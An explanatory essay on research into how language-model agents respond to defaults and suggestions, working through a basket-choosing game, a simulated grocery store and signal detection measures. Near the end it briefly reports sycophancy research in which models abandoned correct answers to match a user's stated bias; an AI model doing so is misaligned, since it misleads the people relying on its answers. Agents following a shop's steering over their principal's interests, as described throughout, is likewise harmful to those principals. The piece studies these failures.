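# Why language-model agents accept worthless suggestions and defaults almost as readily as useful ones

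## What the experiments found, and the terms they use

A language model is a computer system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that acts through tools or an interface. The agents discussed here make choices for someone, for example by opening a shop's website, comparing two kettles and ordering one. In experiments since 2025, such agents have often chosen whichever option a page or prompt put forward, in some cases nearly every time, and some of those options offered no advantage.

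The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and whose interests its choices should serve. If a traveller asks an agent to book a room in Lisbon for under 120 euros, the traveller is the principal, and a good booking suits the traveller, regardless of which rooms the booking site promotes.

A default is an option that takes effect, or is already selected, unless the agent changes it. The ticked box for travel insurance on the booking page is a default, and so is organ donation in a country that registers every adult as a donor until they opt out. A suggestion points out an option without selecting it, like a banner over one of the hotels that reads "popular with couples". Both are nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer choice while leaving every option open. Beshears and Kosowsky (2020), in *Nudging*, a review of the research on people, add that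 a nudge must leave financial incentives unchanged, so a discount on the insurance would not count. Researchers have long known that defaults can influence people's choices, and McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020) start from this finding in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*.

To measure a nudge's effect, we need to know what would have happened without it. A control trial presents the same choice without the default or suggestion, such as the same booking page with the insurance box unticked. If 30 in 100 travellers tick the empty box and 80 in 100 leave a pre-ticked one alone, the default accounts for 50 of those 80.

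### The basket game

Much of the evidence on agents comes from *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, June 2026). The researchers took a game psychologists had built to study nudges in people, turned it into text, and had language models play it.

The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. Every type of prize has a stated value in points, at least 1, and the values always sum to 30. A cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket, anywhere from 0 to 10 and 5 on average, but at the start it shows only a question mark. The player can open cells one at a time, for 2 points each, and can stop at any moment and take a basket. With *p* for the value of each type of prize, *b* for the number of such prizes in the chosen basket, and *k* for the number of cells opened,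 the player earns

net payoff = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ) − 2k

The preprint of *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) includes the full instructions, with a worked example. Prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A player opens three cells and finds 4 A prizes in basket 2, 5 A prizes in basket 4 and 3 B prizes in basket 3. The player takes basket 4, which turns out to hold 4 B prizes as well. The prizes are worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, and the final score is 137 after subtracting 6 for the three reveals.

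Those reveals were not worth the 6 points the player spent on them. An unopened cell holds 5 prizes on average, so an unopened basket is worth an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, and basket 4 was still worth exactly 150 once the player had seen its 5 A prizes. The player had learned only that two other baskets were probably worse than average. A good player opens the cells that could change the choice, mostly in rows where the prizes are valuable, and then stops. A player who picks blindly earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy that Cherep and colleagues use as a benchmark earns about 184.

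Models played by calling separate functions to reveal a cell, select a basket and, where there was a default, accept or decline it. The researchers kept the instructions close to those the human players had read, including the promise of real money at 30 points to the cent. Unlike the booking agent, which acts for a traveller, the agent in this game has no principal. The instruction to get as many points as possible substitutes for a principal's interests, so anyone can calculate whether a choice served them.

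In a default trial, the agent is offered a basket before it has opened anything. If it accepts, the game ends and it has paid for no reveals. If it declines, the game continues like a control trial. The offer is always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their values. The agent learns this from the instructions, which call the offer a "recommended basket" and describe it as the one that would be worth the most if all prizes had the same value. The offer is a default in a looser sense than a ticked box, because nothing takes effect until the agent answers and the offer comes with a recommendation and a reason.

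Suggestions work differently. The control trials have five baskets and the suggestion trials have six. In an early suggestion, the agent reads a line such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" before it has done anything else. The basket is a random one, and the cell that the line mentions, the fullest in that basket, is open free of charge. In a late suggestion, the agent first settles on one of five baskets; then a sixth appears, again with its fullest cell open, and the agent may switch. (The researchers also tested two nudges that put no basket forward: cheaper reveals in one row, which Beshears and Kosowsky's definition would arguably exclude, and tables with six cells already open.)

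The researchers tested fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest were from the 2025 generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model played under three prompting conditions. The first gave it the task instructions alone, the second also asked it to reason step by step, and the third showed it examples of games people had played. Each model completed 340 default trials, 320 suggestion trials and 300 trials of each of the other two kinds under each condition. The human baseline comes from the original experiment, which the researchers matched closely by using the same quiz and practice rounds before the scored games, the same distribution of prizes and the same costs.

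### How often people and agents accepted

The default strongly influenced people. In control trials, they chose the basket that the rule would have offered 51% of the time. When that basket was offered as the default, they chose it 88% of the time. Most models had about the same control rate as people. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception at 34%, roughly the rate expected from choosing blindly if games with two baskets and games with five were equally common. It probably was choosing blindly, since the preprint reports that it almost always chose without opening a cell. With the default present, it chose that basket 99% of the time.

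The table gives the rates from the 2026 article. Where the article's text gives no number but the preprint does, the table shows the preprint's number, marked as such.

| Player | Took the default basket | Took the random basket suggested early |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% (control trials: 51%) | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 99% (preprint) |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 64% (preprint) |
| GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini | 100% | significantly more often than people |
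| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% (control trials: 34%) | significantly more often than people |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | significantly more often than people |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 62% (preprint) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 to 91% (preprint) | significantly more often than people |
| o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | no significant difference from people | no significant difference from people |
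| GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort | 99% | 64% |

The percentages are regression estimates and depend slightly on the statistical model used. The preprint uses a different statistical model on the same human data and estimates people's acceptance of early suggestions at 37%, so a gap of two or three points between any two figures in the table means nothing.

The researchers count an agent as having taken the default if it ends up with the default basket by any route, even after declining the offer. For most models this makes little difference. But without examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every offer in the preprint's breakdown and then chose the same basket anyway in about nine trials out of ten, far more often than in control trials. The offer seems to have influenced the model's choice even though the model declined it, and a count of accepted offers would have missed this.

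Suggestions have no comparable control rate, because the suggested basket is random. A player who ignored the message and chose blindly among the six baskets would take it about 17% of the time. People took it at twice that rate, and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts) took it at nearly four times that rate. The free look at the suggested basket's fullest cell gives a player some reason to prefer that basket, so 17% is not the right baseline.

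The models varied widely in how often they accepted late suggestions. People switched to the new basket 25% of the time and many models 42 to 77% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3 Mini 7%. Accepting less often at that stage makes sense, since the player has already chosen a basket. But o3 Mini accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did and late ones less than a third as often as people did, and it is hard to see what in the game would justify both.

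### What the common summary gets wrong

In the popular account of the study, agents accept both worthless defaults and worthless suggestions. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, correctly says that the suggested baskets were random. It also reports that several models accepted the default 99 to 100% of the time, but leaves out how the researchers chose the default. Given the headline about misleading nudges, readers will naturally take those acceptances for mistakes.

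The defaults were mostly useful, even though the rule behind them is crude. It picks the basket with the most prizes and ignores what they are worth. For example, a table in the instructions shows two baskets with every cell open, the first holding 23 prizes and the second 31. The rule would offer the second, which is worth 182 points at the stated prize values, against 129 for the first. The rule can go wrong when a single type of prize carries most of the points, but accepting the default helps on average, and an agent that accepted every default would do well at the game. Only the suggestions were random. Cherep was correct when he told Dolan that some of the cues are helpful and others are not, so they push agents towards better decisions as well as worse ones.

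The claim that agents accept worthless suggestions almost as readily as useful defaults has to come from comparing the table's two columns, and it fits some models better than others. It fits Claude 3 Haiku closely, since that model accepted 100% of defaults and 99% of random suggestions. It fits GPT-4o poorly, at 100% and 64%, and GPT-5 at minimal effort poorly, at 99% and 64%. Those two models accepted far too many random suggestions by the human standard, but much less often than they accepted defaults.

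Even that comparison is rough, because the two offers are presented differently. The default comes as a direct question with a reason attached, in a game with at most five baskets. The suggestion is a remark about one of six baskets, and the agent doesn't have to answer it. If GPT-4o accepts the default more often than the suggestion, the two columns don't show whether it is responding to the default's higher value or simply finds a yes-or-no question harder to refuse.

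The popular version of the findings leaves out four of the fourteen models: o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, early suggestions or late suggestions. All four were added after the preprint, which covered eight older models. This is one reason why the preprint's title calls agents "hypersensitive" without qualification, while the later article says "most". GPT-5 Mini was also added later but behaved like the older models, so a recent release date does not guarantee that a model will respond as people do.

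I would not take too much comfort from the four. Finding no significant difference does not show that two rates are equal. People are also a lenient standard, because the default made them 37 percentage points more likely to choose the basket.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a run of the basket game on a model released in 2026. The closest experiment is in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents shopped in a simulated online grocery store, buying one of two products in each of six categories. In some runs, the store had already selected one product in each pair. Each product was the default half the time, so the default carried no information about quality and was in that respect closer to a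 worthless default than anything in the basket game.

The agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set high. Without a nudge, the design alone would put the figure near 50%. These results are reported in *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers. In the follow-up, the researchers gave a similar task to three "decision models", a new kind of system that picks from a list of options without writing any text. These models chose the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9% of cases, against 47 to 49% in control trials.

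Kaltenpoth and colleagues take the control figure as a sign that their models chose between the products almost at chance when nothing nudged them. The figure is weak evidence for that, because each product of a pair is the target in half the runs, so a model that always bought the same brand of pasta would also score 50% on pasta. Whether the models had preferences affects what the high acceptance rates mean. An agent that has no preference between two brands, and whose principal has stated none, loses nothing by leaving the preselected one in the basket. But if it would otherwise have bought the other brand for a reason, the default has left its principal worse off. The shop has no right answers, so the experiment cannot show which of these happened.

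## When following a suggestion is worth something

An agent that accepts a suggestion makes a mistake only if it had something better to do. The value of a suggestion is therefore the expected gain from following it over the best use of what the agent already knows:

value of a suggestion = E(suggested option) − [E(best alternative) − cost of finding it]

E is the worth the agent should expect on average, given everything it knows at that moment, including anything it learns from the suggestion. In the basket game, worth is measured in points, and the agent loses 2 points for each cell it checks to find out more. For a booking agent, worth is how well the room suits the traveller, and finding out more takes time and computing.

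The definition adapts an idea from *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020), an earlier paper by the psychologists who built the basket game. *Optimal nudging* models a decision as a series of steps. At each step, the decision maker either gets another piece of information, for a deduction from its overall result, or stops and takes the option with the highest expected utility (how much good it is expected to do the chooser) given its current beliefs. The overall result is the utility of that option minus the deductions. The paper also lists three aims a nudge might have: more people take a particular option, people choose better, or people choose better with less effort. An acceptance rate measures only the first aim, while net points in the basket game measure the third.

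The definition depends on what the agent knows when it chooses, so the eventual outcome doesn't matter. The preprint sometimes uses hindsight instead. It sorts late suggestions by whether the sixth basket really was better than the model's first choice, and Cherep and colleagues write that ideally "models should never change their basket for a suboptimal one". No player could reliably meet that standard with most of the cells hidden. A model that gives up a basket with an expected 160 points for one with an expected 175 has chosen well, even if the second basket turns out to be worth 140.

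The definition also compares a suggestion with the best the agent could do, which may be far better than what it would actually have done. In the control trials for suggestions, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points on average, 7 fewer than a player who picks blindly, because it bought far too many cells. It would have earned more by taking random suggestions without reading them. Comparing suggestions with the model's actual play matters for deciding whether to hide them from it, but that play is too low a standard for judging whether the model chose well.

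### Three meanings of "worthless"

People might call a suggestion worthless because somebody picked it at random, because it tells the agent nothing new, or because following it leaves the principal worse off. A suggestion can have any one of these faults without the others.

Every suggested basket in the game was random, but a random basket can still turn out to be very good. Each suggestion also came with a free look at a cell, which may be enough to show whether the basket is good. Cherep and colleagues are therefore right to conclude only that following a suggestion is "not inherently beneficial", rather than that the suggestions were useless.

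Whether a suggestion is uninformative depends on what its recipient already knows. A banner that calls a hotel "popular with couples" adds nothing for an agent that has already read every review, but it may help one that has read none. In the basket game, a suggestion would be uninformative if it named a basket without showing a cell and the player knew the basket was picked at random. Taking that basket would be as good as taking any other unopened one, but it would be a mistake if the player had already found something better.

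Following a suggestion has negative value when the suggested option is worse than the alternative, even if the suggestion isn't random. Suppose a booking site always promotes the room that pays it the highest commission. An agent that knows this learns from the promotion that the room may be overpriced, so following the suggestion would probably be a bad idea.

### Suggested baskets, worked through

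The sums below come from the rules of the game, not from the study. An unopened basket is worth 150 points on average.

One of the preprint's examples reads "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" There are two types of prizes, with A worth 19 points and B worth 11, so the A prizes are worth 8 × 19 = 152 points. If the B cell holds the usual 5 prizes, it adds 55, for a total of 207.

This is slightly too high, because the game always reveals the fullest cell in the suggested basket, so the B cell can't hold more than 8 prizes. To correct for this, we need to know how the counts vary. According to the instructions for the suggestion games, they are usually between 3 and 7 and never above 10. A bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1.75 fits that description, with about 85% of cells between 3 and 7. It gives an average of 4.8 prizes in the B cell and a basket worth about 205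 points.

The player should take this random suggestion immediately. The most promising cell to open would be an A cell in another basket, but it would change the choice only if it showed 8 or more, which happens about once in 13 tries. Opening it would add less than 1 point on average and use up 2 points. Taking the suggestion earns about 21 points more than the 184 that the best strategy averages over many games.

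Now suppose the message shows 6 A prizes, with A worth 3 points and B worth 27. Taken at face value, the basket is worth 18 + 135 = 153 points, slightly better than average. But no cell in the basket holds more than 6 prizes, so the valuable B cell holds only about 4.2 on average, and the basket is worth about 131. (The exact figure depends on the assumed curve. A standard deviation of 1.5 gives 135 and one of 2 gives 126.)

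The player can easily do better than the suggested basket here. One simple plan is to spend 2 points opening the B cell of a different basket, keep that basket if the cell shows 5 or more, and otherwise take a third basket unopened. This earns about 166 points on average, 35 more than the suggested basket is worth. Spending 10 points to open the B cells of all five other baskets and taking the fullest leaves the player with about 195, so the suggestion has a value of −64 or lower.

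The table compares the two ways of doing the sum for four suggestions in games with two types of prizes. The second row uses the example from the models' instructions.

| Cell shown | Prize values | Basket's worth if the other cell averages 5 | Basket's worth if the cell shown is the fullest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A prizes | A 19, B 11 | 207 | 205 |
| 6 B prizes | A 12, B 18 | 168 | 158 |
| 6 A prizes | A 3, B 27 | 153 | 131 |
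| 5 A prizes | A 15, B 15 | 150 | 129 |

In the last row, an average count turns out to be bad news, because the other cell can only be as full or emptier.

The value of a suggestion also depends on what the player has already found, so the same suggestion is usually worth less after the player has found a good basket than at the start.

### Accepting every random suggestion

A player who accepts every early suggestion without opening any cells earns 150 points on average, the same as a player who picks blindly. The free look gives the player information about the basket without changing its contents, so over many games the baskets worth 205 and those worth 131 average out.

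Players can raise their average score by reading the message before deciding whether to accept the suggestion. Suppose A is worth 19 points and B is worth 11, and a player never opens a cell but knows that the message shows the fullest one. If this player accepts whenever the suggested basket is worth more than 150 points and otherwise takes another basket unopened, the average rises to about 163 points. This player accepts about half of all suggestions. A player who is willing to open cells has better alternatives and should accept fewer, but still some. Accepting some random suggestions is therefore not evidence that an agent chooses badly.

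Most models used the suggestions poorly, judging by their earnings. Cherep and colleagues report that people averaged 171 points in control trials, 171 with early suggestions and 174 with late ones, so the suggestions made little difference to them. Most models earned between 137 and 166 points with a suggestion. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 still matched people.

Some of the weaker models were already playing badly before any suggestion appeared, so their low earnings alone don't show that suggestions lowered them. The evidence is clearer for GPT-4o, which matched people at 171 points in the control trials. No model in the preprint earned more than 159 with an early suggestion, so GPT-4o lost at least 12 points. It could have avoided this loss by ignoring the suggestion and playing as before, with an extra basket to choose from.

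Accepting suggestions too often cannot explain the lowest scores, though. Blindly accepting every suggestion earns 150 points, so a model that averages 137 has probably also spent points on cells that did not improve its choice.

### Why accepting every default paid

Defaults were much more helpful. In the control trials, without a default, people earned 161 points on average, and the models ranged from 143 for GPT-4o Mini to 167 for GPT-5. With a default, people earned 175 and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179.

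In the preprint, the four models that accepted every default (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku) each earned 179.54 points, against 174.92 for people. Their scores are presumably identical because the models faced the same offers, took the same baskets and paid for no cells. Their lead of about 5 points over people is not statistically significant, but accepting every default clearly did them no harm. Claude 3 Haiku gained more than 30 points over the 148 it earned in the control trials.

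We can check whether 179.54 is plausible with the same bell curve. The default is the basket with the most prizes, and its expected worth depends on the size of the table:

| Table | Expected worth of the default basket |
|---|---|
| 2 types of prizes, 5 baskets | about 193 |
| 5 types of prizes, 5 baskets | about 177 |
| 2 types of prizes, 2 baskets | about 171 |
| 5 types of prizes, 2 baskets | about 163 |

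If the four sizes are equally common, the average is 176, which is within the preprint's 95% confidence interval of 175 to 184 for the four models.

The default basket's average worth does not depend on how the 30 points are divided among the prizes. The rule for choosing the default does not use the values, so it raises the average number of every type of prize equally. With two types and five baskets, the default basket holds an average of about 6.45 prizes of each type instead of 5, so its average worth is 30 × 6.45, or about 193 points, whether the values are 15 and 15 or 3 and 27. Unequal values only make the worth vary more from one default to the next.

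What unequal values do change is the alternative. If both types of prizes are worth 15 points, a player who wants to be sure of finding the best of five baskets has to open all ten cells for 20 points. The basket this player finds is the one the default would have offered for free, so declining leaves the player with 173 points instead of 193. But if B is worth 27 and A only 3, the player can open just the five B cells for 10 points, take the fullest, and finish with about 195. Declining is now slightly better. (A smarter player would stop opening cells earlier and do better than this in both games.)

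Cherep and colleagues write that a well-calibrated player's response should "depend on whether the basket is actually attractive". But when the offer arrives, every cell is still hidden, and the player can see only the size of the table and the value of each prize. In very unequal games, this information gives a careful player some reason to decline, but the expected gain from declining is small, so a model that accepts every default loses very little. We therefore can't tell from high earnings whether a model accepted because it understood the rule or because it accepts whatever it is offered.

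### What the prompts told the models

The models received different information about defaults and suggestions. The instructions explained the rule for defaults and the offer repeated it, so a model could work out when the default was likely to be a good choice.

Cherep and colleagues told the models only one thing about suggestions, that some games would "highlight one of the baskets" and show its count for a single type of prize. They did not tell the models that the basket was chosen at random, so a model could take the highlighting itself as a hint that the basket was good. They also did not disclose that the revealed cell was always the fullest in the basket, and a model that doesn't know this has little reason to correct the 153 in the earlier example down to 131.

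The quiz before the game makes the uncorrected sum an even more natural choice. It asks how many prizes of each type a basket has on average, and the right answer is 5. A model that applies this average to the hidden cells of a suggested basket will overestimate what they hold.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose an agent assumes that every hidden cell holds 5 prizes and doesn't plan to open any. It will think the suggested basket is better than average whenever the message shows 6 or more prizes. With the bell curve above, that happens in about 62% of games with two types of prizes and 91% of games with five, because the fullest of five cells is nearly always fuller than average. Games are split evenly between the two kinds, so the agent would accept about 77% of suggestions without treating any as a command.

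That makes GPT-4o's 64% acceptance rate look less strange but doesn't fully justify it. The model could have opened cells in other baskets, and people who read nearly the same instructions accepted only 35% of early suggestions. Claude 3 Haiku's 99% is too high even for this naive agent. Haiku must have accepted many suggestions that showed 5 prizes or fewer, where there is no arithmetic reason to prefer the suggested basket.

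### When two options are equally good

Following an uninformative default doesn't always leave the principal worse off. Suppose a shop sells two brands of spaghetti with the same price, weight and quality, and has already put one in the basket. If the principal doesn't care about the brand, the default has a value of zero. An agent that keeps the preselected brand every time responds strongly to the default but never makes a bad choice. Some agents in the simulated grocery store may have done this.

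Even if the two brands differ slightly, the agent should keep the one already in the basket if comparing the labels would take more time and computing than the better brand is likely to be worth. Callaway and colleagues' model gives the same result because it subtracts the effort of finding out more from the benefit of a better choice.

Keeping the default becomes a mistake once the principal has a reason to prefer the other packet. If the principal can't eat gluten and the shop has preselected ordinary wheat spaghetti, the mistake is serious, and checking the label would have been well worth the effort. The agent keeps the preselected packet at the checkout whether or not the principal has such a reason.

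## Telling indiscriminate acceptance from readiness to accept

An agent that keeps 95% of the products a shop has preselected may be checking every product or none of them. If the shop usually picks something suitable, both habits produce the same acceptance rate. To tell them apart, we need to know how often the agent accepts suggestions that are good for its principal and how often it accepts bad ones. Acceptance is selective if the agent accepts good suggestions more often than bad ones, and indiscriminate if the two rates are nearly the same.

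The gap between the two rates can still mislead. Suppose one agent accepts 99% of good suggestions and 90% of bad ones, while another accepts 50% and 15%. The first agent may judge suggestions just as well as the second but be readier to accept suggestions of either kind, even though its gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 35 for the second, makes it look almost indiscriminate.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

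Psychologists separate judgement from readiness with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that an agent forms an impression of each suggestion and accepts if the impression is good enough. Good suggestions make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some bad suggestions look better than some good ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a good suggestion and that of a bad one, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is how good an impression the agent requires, counted from the midpoint between the two averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which in terms of acceptance are

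d′ = z(acceptance of good) − z(acceptance of bad)

c = −½ [z(acceptance of good) + z(acceptance of bad)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. If d′ is 0, the agent accepts good and bad suggestions at the same rate. The criterion, c, measures willingness to accept, and a negative value means the agent accepts readily.

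| Accepts good suggestions | Accepts bad suggestions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The agents in the top two rows are equally sensitive and differ only in how willing they are to accept suggestions. The agent in the bottom row decides by coin toss. It accepts far fewer suggestions than the agent above it, but it is worse at telling useful ones from worthless ones.

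Dong and colleagues found a real pair of models like those in the top two rows. On a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But they needed opposite corrections, because gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

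The distinction affects how a developer might fix an agent. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been pushed towards acting. This shifted the criterion of all four but did not significantly change their sensitivity, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of them. Training the same models on correct answers raised their sensitivity, and their accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 percentage points.

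### First looks at the highlighted row

One experiment in the basket game has published rates for good and bad cases. The table has five baskets and three types of prizes, and opening a cell normally costs 3 points. In half the games, a randomly chosen row is "on sale" at 1 point per cell. Cherep and colleagues call this highlighting, and they recorded whether the player looked in the highlighted row first. They count the highlight as optimal if that row has the most valuable prize, because its cells reveal the most about what the baskets are worth.

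People looked first in the highlighted row 94% of the time when it was the best row and 57% of the time when it was not. Their sensitivity was therefore z(94%) − z(57%) = 1.55 − 0.18, or about 1.4. Their criterion was about −0.9, so they were also fairly willing to follow the highlight.

Eight of the fourteen models looked at the row first in 83 to 100% of the cases where it was not the best. The right-hand column below shows how often each model would have to look at the row first, in cases where it was the best, to be as sensitive as people.

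| Model | Looked there first when another row was best | Rate in good cases needed to match people's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 99.7% |
| o3 Mini | 93% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 95% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 99.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98% | 99.97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | none |

The experiment is too small to check these rates. Each model played about 900 games across the three prompting conditions. Half had a highlighted row, and that row was the best one about a third of the time, which leaves roughly 150 games per model. At a rate of 99.97%, a model would miss the best row about once in 3,300 such games.

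### Why rates near 100% are hard to use

z rises steeply near the top of the scale. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.03 to z, while moving from 99% to 99.9% adds almost 0.8, and at 100% z is infinite.

In separate runs at two reasoning settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked first in the highlighted row 100% of the time when that row was the best. If it did the same in the run that produced the 86%, the formula gives an infinite d′. Researchers often avoid this by adding half a case to each count, which turns 150 out of 150 into 99.7% and gives a d′ of about 1.6, higher than people's. With 50 out of 50, the same correction gives about 1.3, slightly lower than people's. The model's behavior is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the number of games.

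Gemini 2.5 Pro may only have been more willing than people to start with the highlighted row, so the 86% does not show that it was worse at recognising the best one. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked first at the highlighted row in 100% of the bad cases, so its first looks show no sign that it was sensitive to the row's quality.

Graded ratings can show that a model distinguishes between cases even when it gives them the same yes-or-no answer. In a pilot study reported in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. But Claude Opus 4.6 also rated its confidence, and those ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69 to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that accepts every basket could likewise be asked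 to rate each one, to test whether it can tell useful baskets from worthless ones.

Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open-weight models, and these separated human from AI texts well even though the models' own answers did not. A low d′ therefore shows that an agent's choices discriminate poorly, but the model may still have information that it doesn't use when choosing.

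### A cheap row can be worth opening

The highlighted row is cheaper as well as more prominent, so looking there first can be sensible even if another prize is worth more. One of the preprint's examples has prizes worth 1, 13 and 16 points. With the bell curve from the previous section, opening one cell and keeping that basket if the count is high gains about 0.69 times the prize's value on average. Opening the whole row and taking the fullest basket gains about 2.04 times its value. After subtracting the cost of the cells, the gains are:

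| Row | Cost per cell | Gain from opening one cell | Gain from opening all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point prize, on sale | 1 | −0.3 | −3 |
| 13-point prize, on sale | 1 | 7.9 | 22 |
| 16-point prize, full price | 3 | 8.0 | 18 |

If the 13-point row is on sale, a player does about equally well in either row by opening one cell, and better in the discounted row by opening all five. If the 1-point row is on sale, opening its cells is a waste. Cherep and colleagues count both cases as suboptimal.

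Some of people's 57% and the models' 83 to 98% was therefore probably good play. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100% is harder to justify, since a row chosen at random will sometimes have a nearly worthless prize. But a wasted first look loses only 1 point. In the preprint by Cherep and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro earned 165 points without highlighting and 175 with it, not significantly less than people's 179.

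Two models made the opposite error. When the highlighted row was the best, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked there first only 24% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku only 1% of the time. Haiku had accepted 99% of random suggestions, so its readiness to accept a basket did not carry over to looking first at the discounted row. Dong and colleagues found a similar inconsistency across benchmarks: a model's criterion on their own test had almost no correlation with its criterion on three of four others.

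### Defaults and late suggestions, split by quality

The preprint also splits acceptance of defaults by whether the default was the best basket. Most models accepted both kinds at very high rates. People accepted defaults less often, but they also accepted both kinds about equally.

We should expect a d′ near zero here, because every cell is hidden when the offer arrives and the prize values are only a weak clue. With two baskets and two prizes worth 15 points each, the basket with more prizes is always at least as good as the other. With prizes worth 27 and 3, it is the better one in about 79% of games. A player who can see only the values has little chance to be selective, so the low d′ is almost no evidence about the player's judgement.

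Late suggestions are a fairer test, because by then the player can see one cell of the new basket and perhaps several others. According to the preprint's main text, all eight models were sensitive to late suggestions and took them even when the new basket was worse. The caption of the corresponding figure qualifies this, describing o3 Mini and the Gemini and Claude models as more robust. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, then, clearly switched to worse baskets at a high rate.

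Some of those switches may have been good play, since they are classified in the preprint by their results, which the player couldn't know in advance. Suppose A prizes are worth 19 points and B prizes 11. The player holds a basket with 7 A prizes and an unopened B cell, and the new basket shows 8 A prizes. Switching gains about 17 points on average, but the new basket is worse about one time in four.

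A similar distinction appears in research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user's stated views. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models gave in to the prompt's bias more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right. They were therefore somewhat selective, but they still abandoned a fair number of correct answers.

### Six open cells

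The last experiment with the basket game removes the recommendation. The player starts with six cells open in a table of five baskets and five types of prizes, and can open more for 2 points each. Three of the six are always random. The other three are also random in the first version, are the cells with counts furthest from 5 in the second, and are the cells that a model of human decision-making picks to help people most in the third. Only the quality of the free information differs between versions, since the number of open cells is the same.

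| Player | Random cells | Extreme cells | Cells chosen to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| o3 Mini | 168 | 174 | 180 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 168 | 172 | 178 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 152 | 159 | 170 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

Ten of the fourteen models improved from each version to the next, as people did. GPT-4o Mini did not, and its score stayed between 130 and 138 points.

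A player can improve without understanding much. By the same bell curve, a player who opens nothing, ignores the prize values and takes the basket with the fullest open cell earns about 161 points with random cells and 167 with extreme ones. That is nearly as much as people earned. Claude 3 Haiku earned less than this player in both versions, so its steady rise is weak evidence that it used the information well. GPT-5, o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini earned clearly more.

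### Good use of information alongside over-acceptance

o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini are the most interesting cases. They accepted 99 to 100% of defaults, took random early suggestions significantly more often than people, and usually looked first in the highlighted row even when another was best. Yet they earned at least as much as people when they had six open cells and no recommendation. A general inability to tell good baskets from bad ones can't explain that combination.

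These models may judge a suggested basket reasonably well but set too low a standard for accepting it, or they may stop using their judgement once a basket is suggested. The six-cell experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it gives the player nothing to accept or refuse.

The method that Dong and colleagues use for tool decisions could. They plot how often a model says yes against how strong the case for saying yes is, and fit a curve. For suggestions, with *v* as the value of the suggestion in points, the curve would be

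P(accept) = σ(a(v − τ))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *a* is the steepness and *τ* is the value at which the agent accepts half the time. A good agent has a steep curve that crosses 50% near zero. An agent that judges well but accepts too readily has a steep curve that crosses far below zero, and one that ignores quality has a flat curve. Cherep and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could try this with the early suggestions.

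Such a test would also need to vary the question. Dong and colleagues found that a few models looked reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No", which became clear when answering "No" meant acting. An agent that accepts every default might likewise prefer to accept, whatever the offer.

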